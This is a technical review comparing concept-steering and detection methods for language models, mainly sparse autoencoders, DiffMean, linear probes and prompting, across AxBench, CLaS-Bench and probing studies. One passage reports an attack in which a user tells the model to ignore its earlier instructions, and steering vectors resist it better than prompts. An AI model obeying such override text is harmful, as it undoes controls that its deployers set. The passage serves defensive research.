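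Steering methods that edit activations also need a strength setting. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, using half of the ten instructions to choose the strength and the other half to score it. Scoring on separate instructions prevents a strength that did well by chance from inflating the score. With only five responses per strength, the chosen strength will often not be the best available, but this error makes a method look worse than it is. The scores are also averaged over 500 concepts per site.

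### The results

The table gives averages over all sites. Steering scores run from 0 to 2. A dash means the method was not part of that test.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
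| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.914 | – |

In detection, Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between DiffMean, the probe and ReFT-r1. Each ranks a random passage without the concept above a random passage with it about 6% of the time, compared with about 31% for the SAE.

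The bag-of-words result limits what the detection scores can show. That classifier only counts words and has no access to the model's activations, yet it reached 0.914, so reading the activations added at most 0.03. Wu and colleagues note that it exploits statistical regularities in text written by a language model. When GPT-4o mini has to include baseball in an answer about compound interest, it probably uses obvious words such as "inning" and "home run". The hard negatives are meant to prevent this shortcut, but a passage about a sales pitch contains "pitch" without the usual baseball words around it, so counting words can still be enough to tell the two apart. The gap between counting words and reading activations could be larger on human text that refers to a concept indirectly, and the methods could rank differently.

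In steering, prompting did best on average, followed by the fine-tuning methods. ReFT-r1 came fairly close to LoRA, and every other method that edits activations was far behind. A response scores zero if it fails any of the three criteria and between 1 and 2 otherwise, so the averages put bounds on the share of responses that succeeded at least partly on all three. That share is between 45% and 89% for prompting, 12% and 24% for DiffMean, and 8% and 17% for the SAE. Prompting's average is still well below the maximum of 2, so AxBench does not suggest that prompting has solved control.

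The full fine-tuning score covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts, while most of the other scores in the table cover both models and 500 concepts per site, so it is not comparable with them. On the 2B model alone, full fine-tuning scored 0.676, below the averages for prompting (0.715) and LoReFT (0.712) and above the average for LoRA (0.639). Twenty concepts are too few to say much about differences of this size.

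The averages also hide how much the results depend on the model and the layer:

| Steering score | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

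(Prompting does not act on a particular layer. It has two scores for each model because each site has its own concepts.)

Prompting and LoReFT are practically tied on the 2B model, so prompting's overall lead comes entirely from the 9B model. This is probably because the larger model follows instructions better, which helps prompting but not a vector added to the activations. If so, prompting's lead should be at least as large on much more capable models, but AxBench didn't test any.

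DiffMean and ReFT-r1 steer much better at the earlier of the two layers in each model. DiffMean scores about 70% higher than the SAE at the earlier layers, but leads it by only about 0.02 to 0.03 at the later ones. A paper that tested only the later layers could have concluded that DiffMean and SAEs steer about equally well.

Wu and colleagues also report win rates, which show how often a method outscores the SAE on the same concept, with a tie counting as half a win. In the text of their January 2025 preprint, ReFT-r1 wins 88.0% of the time and DiffMean 61.6%, but in the table the rates are 81.8% and 58.7%. They also write in one passage that a detector takes the highest of its scores for individual tokens, and in another that it takes the mean. Neither discrepancy changes the order of the methods, and the abstract of the ICML 2025 conference version gives the same overall ranking. But anyone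 who quotes a win rate from the preprint should say whether it comes from the text or the table.

### Good detectors can steer badly

The linear probe is one of the best detectors in AxBench but one of the worst steering methods. The probe and DiffMean both produce a direction for the same concept from the same examples, and their detection scores are within 0.002 of each other, but DiffMean steers more than twice as well.

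A small example shows how it can happen. Suppose each activation has two numbers. Between passages with and without baseball, the first number differs by 3 on average and the second by 0.5. The first number varies a lot from passage to passage, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.1. DiffMean is simply (3, 0.5), so it points mostly along the first number. If the two numbers vary independently and follow normal distributions, the best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance:

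probe direction = (3/1², 0.5/0.1²) = (3, 50)

The probe points almost entirely along the second number, because that number is the more reliable sign of baseball. Both directions detect baseball very well, with an AUROC above 0.98. If we steer by adding a vector of length 3, DiffMean changes the activation by about (2.96, 0.49), almost exactly the real difference between the two groups. The probe changes it by about (0.18, 2.99), so the first number barely moves and the second moves six times as far as the real difference. If the model's later layers use the first number to control whether it writes about baseball, steering with the probe will have little effect at normal strengths and will produce unnatural activations at high ones.

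Wu and colleagues did not test whether this happened in Gemma. Tuning is another possible reason. For the methods that learn directions, they chose training settings using only detection results, and settings that make a probe detect well may not make it steer well. They chose ReFT-r1's settings the same way, but it still steered far better than the probe, so tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

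A baseline can be strong for one task and weak for another. A paper could use AxBench's numbers to report that an SAE scores 68% higher at steering than a linear probe trained on labelled data. This would be accurate, and the probe is a respected method, but the SAE scores lower than DiffMean and less than a fifth as high as prompting. A paper could also show that an SAE detects concepts better than PCA and leave out DiffMean, which takes no more compute. To judge whether a comparison includes the best simple method, a reader needs to know what works for that task. Prompting does well on both AxBench tasks, so leaving it out of either comparison is hard to justify.

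### Choosing latents with labels

The SAE's poor detection score could mean that the dictionary contains no latent that detects the concept well, or that it contains one but the testers chose a different latent because of its label. Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead raises the score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to DiffMean. For most concepts, then, the dictionary did contain a latent that detected the concept well in these data, but it was often not the one with the matching label.

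The improved version needs the same 144 labelled examples as DiffMean. Someone who has those examples can compute DiffMean directly and get a better detector without training an SAE. The version with labels also performs only about as well as counting words, at 0.917 against 0.914.

The same selection didn't help with steering. The score went from 0.165 to 0.157, a change small enough to be chance even with 2,000 concepts. Selecting by AUROC favors latents that are active when a text contains the concept. It doesn't test what the model writes when the latent is turned up, and the probe's results show that a direction can be good for detecting a concept but bad for steering.

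Selecting latents by their effect on the output might therefore work better. Jørgensen and Hansen present their 2026 paper as a partial rebuttal of AxBench on these grounds. They report that SAEs can steer about as well as LoRA when the latents are properly selected and labelled.

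## Was AxBench fair to sparse autoencoders?

AxBench probably underestimated how well SAEs can steer. Later papers report scores two to three times as high, mostly because they chose latents differently. But much of that increase comes from testing SAEs on concepts that suit them, and no SAE score in those papers matches prompting. Critics have objected mainly to how AxBench chose its latents and to its comparison of SAEs with prompting.

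### Latents that detect a concept and latents that produce it

AxBench took each concept from a latent's automatically generated label, then steered with that latent. The label may misdescribe the passages that activate the latent, or it may describe them correctly while steering with the latent has a different effect on the model's output.

Wu and colleagues' results partly support the objection, since choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection. This method did not improve steering, but it still chose latents by what activates them, so the steering result does not test the second fault.

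Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined that fault. They call latents "features" and distinguish input features, which respond to a pattern in the text the model reads, from output features, which make the model write particular words. One of their input features is active on the word "primary". When they turned it up strongly after the words "She saw a", the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". One of their output features promotes the word "hair". When they turned it up moderately, the model continued the same opening by describing a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

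To find output features, Arad and colleagues first work out which words a latent promotes. They normalise the latent's direction and multiply it by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. They keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. Then they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and record its predictions for the next token, once normally and once with the latent turned up. In each case they take whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest and compute:

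P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P(latent turned up) − P(normal)

Here p is the token's probability, r is its rank among all tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. For example, suppose the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, and the best of the 20 normally ranks 3,000th, with a probability of 0.00001. If the best ranks 2nd with a probability of 0.3 when the latent is turned up, the output score is almost exactly 0.3. The rank makes little difference because 1 − r/V stays close to 1 unless the token ranks in the tens of thousands. In practice, the score is therefore the increase in the probability of one token.

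The output score uses neither labelled data nor the latent's label, so a latent can have a high output score even if its label is wrong.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on both measures. Latents in the first half of the layers mostly behaved as input features, and high output scores appeared mainly in the last third. Few latents scored highly on both. If this holds generally, a latent that detects a concept well will often be a bad choice for steering, which fits what AxBench found.

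### How much the output score helps

Arad and colleagues then returned to AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B and dropped every latent whose output score fell below a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.1, worked best at both layers:

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
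| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to AxBench's SAE scores. Relative to their own rerun, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. About three quarters of the total increase at layer 31 was already present before filtering. They suggest that their rerun differed from AxBench because they may have drawn different instructions or because the LLM judge may be unstable, neither of which involves choosing better latents.

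The filter also changes which concepts are tested, because each AxBench concept belongs to one latent and dropping the latent removes the concept. Suppose an SAE scores 0.6 on 40 concepts and 0.1 on another 60, which averages 0.3. Removing the 60 raises the average to 0.6, although the SAE steers no concept better than before. Arad and colleagues copied the rival methods' scores from AxBench, which cover all 500 concepts per layer, and did not rerun LoRA or DiffMean on the concepts that passed the filter. Someone who needs a particular concept can use the output score to predict that its latent will steer badly, but the score doesn't supply a better latent.

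Two of their comparisons favor SAEs slightly more than the table justifies. They write that at layer 20 the filtered SAE reaches 90.7% of the best comparable method's performance, but that figure is relative to LoRA. ReFT-r1 scored higher than LoRA, and the filtered SAE reaches 87% of its score. They also report that SAEs lead all "representation-based" methods at layer 31, but this leaves out LoReFT, which also edits activations and scored 0.764 there.

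### Other ways to choose latents

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, ran AxBench's steering test on 90 SAEs they had trained, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. They used 100 automatically labelled concepts for each SAE. Without selecting latents, the average score was 0.133 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.171 on Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.142 on Gemma-2-9B. These scores are close to AxBench's, so the low scores do not depend on the specific SAEs AxBench used.

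Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. They measure confidence on the k most probable tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

A low C means that those k tokens hold large probabilities. They compute C with and without the latent turned up, and prefer latents that change it most in either direction. This raised the three averages to 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289, compared with 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 for selection by output score. However, they sorted the latents into tiers by their measure, tested the tiers for steering, and kept the best tier for each SAE. Some of the gain may therefore be luck from reporting the best of several settings. Like Arad and colleagues, they also changed the set of concepts by dropping latents.

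Their study mainly tested whether more interpretable SAEs steer better. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated interpretability test. They compared every pair of SAEs and found a Kendall correlation of 0.30, meaning the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs.

According to their abstract, the correlation vanishes once they select latents by token confidence. But this second analysis correlates interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not the steering score after selection. An SAE that started with a higher score could gain the same percentage as the others and still score higher afterward. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much selection will help, but it leaves open whether interpretability matters for steering with well-chosen latents.

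All these experiments steer with one latent at a time, which may limit SAEs' performance because SAE training can split one concept across several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents only by how strongly their activity correlates with a behavior is suboptimal, and suggests also including these split latents.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

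Jørgensen and Hansen went further than filtering and replaced the automatic labels with users' tags from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including ones on sports, law, cooking and physics. For each post they computed the share of tokens on which a latent was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted the latent as detecting the tag.

They scored each pairing of a latent with a tag by a modified F1 score. The ordinary F1 score combines hits, false alarms and misses:

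F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + false alarms + misses)

Their version multiplies the false alarms by a factor that depends on how common the tag is. With their setting, each false alarm for a tag on 2% of posts counts about 20 times. This favors latents that are active almost only on posts with the tag, even if they miss some of those posts. Jørgensen and Hansen then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs.

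Jørgensen and Hansen tested these latents on Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, with 20 instructions per pair and 20 steering strengths. They chose a strength for each latent and scored it on instructions not used to choose it. They contrast this with AxBench, which they say used the same strength for all latents. But Wang and colleagues say AxBench chose a strength for each concept, and so does *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares four authors with AxBench. The real difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen used 15 instructions to choose each strength, while AxBench used five.

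On several forums, the SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still did better on the same tags and instructions. SAEs and prompting were close on the concept score alone, so most of the SAEs' remaining disadvantage must come from relevance and fluency. For example, with the "China" latent turned up, the model answered a request for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. Other latents did less harm. With "alcohol" turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" as "bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

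The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the 50 pairs because one of the dictionary's roughly 131,000 latents fitted the tag well. Their scores measure how well an SAE performs when it has a good latent for the concept, not how often it will have one for a user's concept. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts and from layers 20 and 31. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on AxBench's labels, and LoRA might have as well. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest prompting's higher score may be because the model understands simple labels better. Only the comparison with prompting uses the same concepts for both methods, and prompting scored higher than the SAEs.

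The method also needs labelled data, and every tag has at least 50 tagged posts. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run DiffMean on these posts, so they did not test whether an SAE steers better than the simplest method that could use the same data.

Some of their checks do support the case for SAEs. They tuned their settings only on layer 32 and on seven of the forums, and saw broadly similar results elsewhere. They also steered with the selected latents under their original automatic labels, and these still did better than random latents, even without the output score. AxBench's average therefore includes many latents that steer worse than the best ones in the dictionary, whatever their labels. Removing the output score altogether made only a modest difference, which suggests that a good match with a tag already picks out many of the latents that steer well. (Their threshold for the output score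 was also a hundred times lower than the one that worked best for Arad and colleagues.)

The method did not transfer to every model. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different public set of SAEs.

They also criticised the judge. When they amplified a latent labelled "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. A judge that strict will penalise latents whose labels are nearly right. A trial with students found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one kind of steering over another, but it was too small to be conclusive.

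### Is prompting a fair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers trained the model to follow instructions but not to respond sensibly to a vector added to its activations. A loss to prompting could therefore reflect the model's training more than any fault in the direction the SAE found.

This is a good reason not to treat the steering score as a measure of how well an SAE represents a concept. But it doesn't help a user who wants to control the model. That user can write an instruction regardless of why it works, and Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting's lead matters for most practical applications. In the blog post *On representation steering*, AxBench's first author, Zhengxuan Wu (2025), calls prompting "the de facto way of controlling LMs" and recommends always starting with it as a baseline.

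He also disputes the common argument that steering vectors are worth using because they need little memory and computation. A prompt needs more of both, since the model has to keep its tokens in memory and attend to them when generating each new one. For a typical model with 7 billion parameters and a context of about 4,000 tokens, he estimates that a 100-token steering prompt adds about 2.5% to the memory used for the context, compared with 0.02% for a steering vector. The extra computation is well below 1% in both cases. The savings from a steering vector are therefore rarely enough to make up for worse results.

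Even without prompting in AxBench, SAEs would still steer worse on average than DiffMean, which uses the difference between two average activations. DiffMean also adds a vector to the activations, so it faces the same difficulty as SAEs. The objection to prompting therefore explains only part of the gap between SAEs and the top of the table.

### Does prompting still lead?

Wu, Yu and colleagues have since trained much better steering vectors with a method called reference-free preference steering (RePS). For each instruction, RePS uses one response that contains the concept and one that doesn't. It trains the vector so that adding it to the activations makes the response with the concept more probable relative to the other, and removing its direction from the activations makes the response without it more probable. RePS can also train LoRA and LoReFT.

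The table shows prompting and the best of the three RePS versions for each model. (The tests on the two larger models used 100 concepts and allowed longer responses, so scores in different columns are not comparable.)

| Steering score | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Best version of RePS | 0.805 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |

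RePS beats prompting on the smallest model but reaches only about 83% of prompting's score on the other three. Part of the progress came from better tuning. Wu, Yu and colleagues searched 72 combinations of settings for each method on the smaller models, and varied the steering strength during training. With these changes, even a vector trained in the ordinary way, to make the example responses more probable, scored 0.788 on the 9B model at layer 20, where ReFT-r1 had scored 0.630. AxBench's original scores for trained vectors were therefore well below what such vectors can achieve.

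Prompting's lead also depends on a cooperative user. Wu, Yu and colleagues used the reversed concept score to measure how well each method keeps a concept out of the responses. Without an attack, prompting did better on all four models. They then took 20 rule-based concepts and had the user tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. On Gemma-3-27B, the RePS vector scored 0.734 and an instruction placed before the user's request scored 0.275. The vector also scored clearly higher on Gemma-3-12B. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored higher at layer 20 but slightly lower at layer 31. A user can override an instruction more easily than an edit to the model's activations, so steering may be the better choice when users try to undo the control.

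Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, came closer to prompting on AxBench itself. They trained a second language model to produce steering vectors. It reads a written description of the concept, together with the main model's activations on the user's request, and outputs a vector made for that request. They trained it on about 16,000 concepts and tested it both on 500 of those and on 500 new ones:

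| Steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, concepts seen in training | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting, same concepts | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer, new concepts | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| Prompting, same concepts | 0.762 | 1.091 |

HyperSteer matched prompting on concepts it was trained on. On new concepts, it scored about 14% lower than prompting on the larger model and 20% lower on the smaller one. The new concepts are the fairer test because prompting needs no training on any concept. Still, HyperSteer's score of 0.934 on new concepts is far above the 0.630 that ReFT-r1 achieved on concepts it was trained on. HyperSteer is also somewhat similar to prompting, since it starts from written instructions and processes them with a modified copy of the main model.

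In these results, prompting still does best on AxBench for models with 9 billion or more parameters, except that HyperSteer matches it on concepts HyperSteer was trained on. Jørgensen and Hansen's 2026 results don't change that. The methods that came close to prompting all learned from example responses that show the concept, and none of them is an SAE.

### A task on which prompting loses

The order of the methods can change with the task. Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *CLaS-Bench*, tested whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language. They put 70 questions to Llama-3.1-8B in each of 32 languages and steered the answers toward each target language. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and their relevance to the question. The average scores were:

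| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| DiffMean on raw activations | 84.5 |
| Neurons specific to a language | 80.1 |
| Prompting, instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Prompting, instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 |
| DiffMean on SAE latents | 42.3 |

Prompting scored only 7.1 when the target language was English. For example, the model answered in Russian when it was asked a question in Russian and told to respond in English. But both prompts did better than DiffMean on Tibetan, Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese and Swahili. Prompting may also be a weak baseline in this comparison. Gurgurov and colleagues added one short sentence such as "Respond in German" to the question, but reported each steering method at its best layer and strength. In AxBench, a language model wrote a fuller instruction for every concept. CLaS-Bench shows that steering can beat a simple prompt, but a better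 prompt might have done as well as steering.

The gap between the two versions of DiffMean matters more for SAEs, because bad labels can't explain it. The SAE version doesn't pick out a latent by its label. It averages the activity of every latent over text in the target language, subtracts the average for the source language, and adds the difference to the latents before decoding. The decoder is linear, so the resulting direction is:

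SAE direction = DiffMean direction − (mean error in target language − mean error in source language)

The error is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the SAE made the same average error in every language, the two directions would be identical. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from reconstruction error or from training data that covered some languages poorly. The SAE version's scores do vary greatly between languages, from 85.4 for Chinese to 10.0 for Japanese and about 6 for several others.

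However, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* notes that the two averages come from different layers (DiffMean's best result was at layer 20 and the SAE version's at layer 25) and concludes that the comparison can't isolate the SAE as the cause. Layer 20 was one of the five layers with SAEs available, and the SAE version did no better there than its reported best of 42.3, so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The choice of strength might explain more of it. Gurgurov and colleagues write that the SAE version did best at the highest of the three strengths they describe, so a stronger edit could have done better (although the survey gives a lower strength for the reported result). Rerunning both versions at layer 20, over a wider range of strengths, would show how much of the gap comes from the SAE itself.

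## Do sparse autoencoder probes beat ordinary linear probes?

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes usually do not beat ordinary linear probes. Across 113 datasets, adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods slightly lowered the average result. In the best-known reports in favour of SAEs, the SAE probes used the whole passage, while the baseline used only the last token or combined the tokens badly.

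AxBench tested detection with one latent per concept, but detecting a concept may take several. An *SAE probe* is a linear classifier trained on the activity levels of many latents, whereas an ordinary linear probe is trained on the raw activations. Training either one requires labelled examples.

The SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they contain no information that the activation lacks. Researchers hope the latents make the right answer easier to find. An activation in Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 numbers, so with only 20 labelled passages, many directions will separate baseball from other topics, most of them by chance. A classifier that can use only a few meaningful latents, one of which already represents baseball, has fewer ways to separate the passages by chance.

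### Two favourable reports

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, described experiments at Anthropic on a single task, telling harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. Their baseline was logistic regression, a standard linear probe, on raw activations from the model's middle layer. One version used only the last token of the prompt. The other used max-pooling, which keeps the highest value that each number in the activation reaches anywhere in the prompt. They built the SAE probe in the same two ways.

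With max-pooling, the SAE probe roughly matched or slightly beat the baseline on synthetic prompts. On prompts written by people, raw activations from the last token did better in a small model, and raw activations also did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE probe had its clearest advantage on synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or converted to base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. Its AUROC on these prompts was 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations.

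The SAE behind that result was trained on data that was 90% biology, so it learned from a large amount of relevant unlabeled text that the baseline could not use. That is an advantage for someone who has such text and can train an SAE on it, but it doesn't show that an off-the-shelf SAE would do the same. Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It did about as well as the classifier trained on the latents, so a good score for the latents did not mean that the SAE had gathered the relevant information into them. The researchers did not look into why the residual worked so well, but suggest that the SAE leaves traces of every latent's direction in it.

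Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary. They call raw activations "a strong baseline" that may be preferable where performance matters most.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a more confident claim in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They tested Gemma 2 models on safety tasks such as detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), harmful requests and toxic text in several languages. They summed each latent's activations over all tokens, then replaced the total with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise. They trained logistic regression on the whole dictionary of up to 131,000 latents. On toxic text, this gave F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the probe on raw activations.

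That probe used only the last token. The other baseline, TF-IDF, counts words across the whole text, giving more weight to rare ones, and doesn't use the model. Only the SAE probe used the model's activations over the whole text, so its gain of about 0.05 could come from the SAE or from reading more tokens.

The ranking also depended on whether the comparison used peak or average scores. In an experiment that included transfer between languages, the full dictionary had the highest peak score, but sets of 10 to 50 selected latents had a higher average and varied less.

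### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which SAE probes help. They used 113 datasets of texts, each labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message is spam, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and used only the last token's activations.

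To build an SAE probe, they compared each latent's average level on positive and negative training examples, kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference, and trained logistic regression on those. With three dictionary sizes, this made six SAE probes. They compared them with five methods on raw activations:

- logistic regression
- PCA regression, which first compresses the activation to its main directions of variation
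- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network

Each baseline could choose among ten settings, using validation data.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much a practitioner would gain from adding SAE probes to their methods, in a test they call the "quiver of arrows". The practitioner tries every available method, picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and uses it on the test data. The researchers did this once with the five baselines and once with the SAE probes added, and compared the two test scores.

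Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. A practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score would choose the SAE probe and get 0.88 on the test data, which is 0.02 lower than if logistic regression had been the only option. Adding an SAE probe to the options improves the test result only if it scores higher than logistic regression on both the validation and test data.

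With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. Average test performance fell slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because plenty of clean data leaves little room for a helpful restriction. They then made the task harder in four ways:

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes |
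| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Test texts altered, for example by translation, on 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the quiver test relies on validation data that resemble the test data. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful gain at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise. Under distribution shift, ordinary logistic regression usually did better. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, though Kantamneni and colleagues did not repeat the distribution shift tests on that model.

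The quiver test has a weakness when data are very scarce. With a handful of examples, several methods often get a perfect validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke such ties in favour of the SAE, so their results there partly reflect the tie-breaking rule. However, they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probe did worse on average in every condition.

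In theory, SAE probes seemed most promising under distribution shift, since a latent that represents a concept should activate on it in any form. One dataset tests whether a probe can detect the phrase "living room" in a text. A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one, so it represented an English phrase more than the idea of a living room.

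They also considered whether the SAE probes had relied on irrelevant latents. On three datasets, they had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant. This raised AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, far less than the probes had lost in the shift.

Bricken and colleagues had found the opposite with translated prompts. The SAEs' training data may explain much of the difference, since theirs were trained mostly on biology and the public Gemma SAEs mostly on English. A single task may also have happened to suit SAEs.

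### The same team's earlier, positive result

A few months before the paper, two of its authors, Subhash and Josh, reached a more favourable conclusion in a blog post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" Across more than 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of tests over all training sizes, and in 35% of tests with fewer than 34 training examples. When Subhash and Josh flipped a large share of the labels, SAE probes won on more than 60% of datasets. The post now opens with a note that the results have become "substantially more negative".

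The post's win rates conflict less with the paper's averages than they appear to. Subhash and Josh warned that SAE probes' wins and losses were both largest when there was little data. Suppose an SAE probe wins 35% of the time by 0.03 and loses the other 65% by the same amount. There would be many wins to report, but always using the SAE probe would lose 0.009 on average. The wins are useful only if someone can predict which datasets they will occur on, which is what the quiver test checks.

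The post had also picked its SAE by how often each one beat the baselines on test data. This favours SAEs, though the post picked the best baseline on test data too. The paper is more careful, but Kantamneni and colleagues disclose that they used test results in standard conditions to choose which SAEs and how many latents to use, which they call a slight leakage.

### How pooling created an advantage

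The paper still had to explain why Bricken and colleagues had seen SAE probes do well. One candidate was pooling, since the main tests had used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built SAE probes that took each latent's highest level anywhere in the text, and tested them on a random subset of their datasets:

| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
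| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens | Last token or all tokens | 8.7% |

A paper that included only the first two rows could have accurately reported that pooling made SAE probes nine times as likely to win, even though only the SAE probes had gained access to the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the baseline a good way to use the whole text, more than half of the wins disappeared.

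They describe the subset as 60 datasets, but a 2.2% win rate isn't possible with 60, since one win is 1.7% and two are 3.3%. The only total up to 60 that gives all three percentages is 46, with 1, 9 and 4 wins. They don't explain the difference. The pattern is the same either way, but it depends on a handful of datasets, and changing the outcome on one changes the win rate by about two points.

The baseline needed different pooling because max-pooling suits latents much better than raw activations. A latent is zero on most tokens and rises when its concept appears, so its maximum shows whether the concept appeared anywhere. The numbers in a raw activation can be positive or negative, and a concept usually corresponds to a combination of them, so the maximum of any one number usually doesn't show this.

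For example, suppose a two-number activation indicates baseball when the first number minus the second is large. One token has the activation (3, −4), which scores 7, and another has (−1, 5), which scores −6. Max-pooling takes the higher value in each position, giving (3, 5), which scores −2. The first token's strong evidence of baseball is lost, and the pooled vector isn't the activation of any token in the text. Bricken and colleagues pooled the activations for their baseline this way, so it used the whole prompt, but poorly. They also suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of probe.

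Kantamneni and colleagues built such a probe for raw activations. It learns two vectors, q and v. The first decides how much each token counts, and the second measures the evidence at that token:

aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and the weights aₜ add up to 1. Suppose a text has three tokens, and only the second concerns baseball. Multiplying the activations by q gives 0, 4 and 0, and multiplying them by v gives −1, 5 and −1. The second token gets about 96% of the weight, and the score is about 4.8. A probe on the last token would score −1, and a plain average would score 1.

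A few of their individual AUROC results show what this changed:

| Dataset | Baseline, last token | Best pooled SAE probe | Baseline, attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Questions about belief states | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

On hate speech, the SAE probe's lead of 0.066 over the first baseline becomes a deficit of 0.024 against the second. On the questions about belief states, the SAE probe stays ahead, but by only 0.007. (The middle column shows the best of several SAE probes on test data, so it flatters them a little.)

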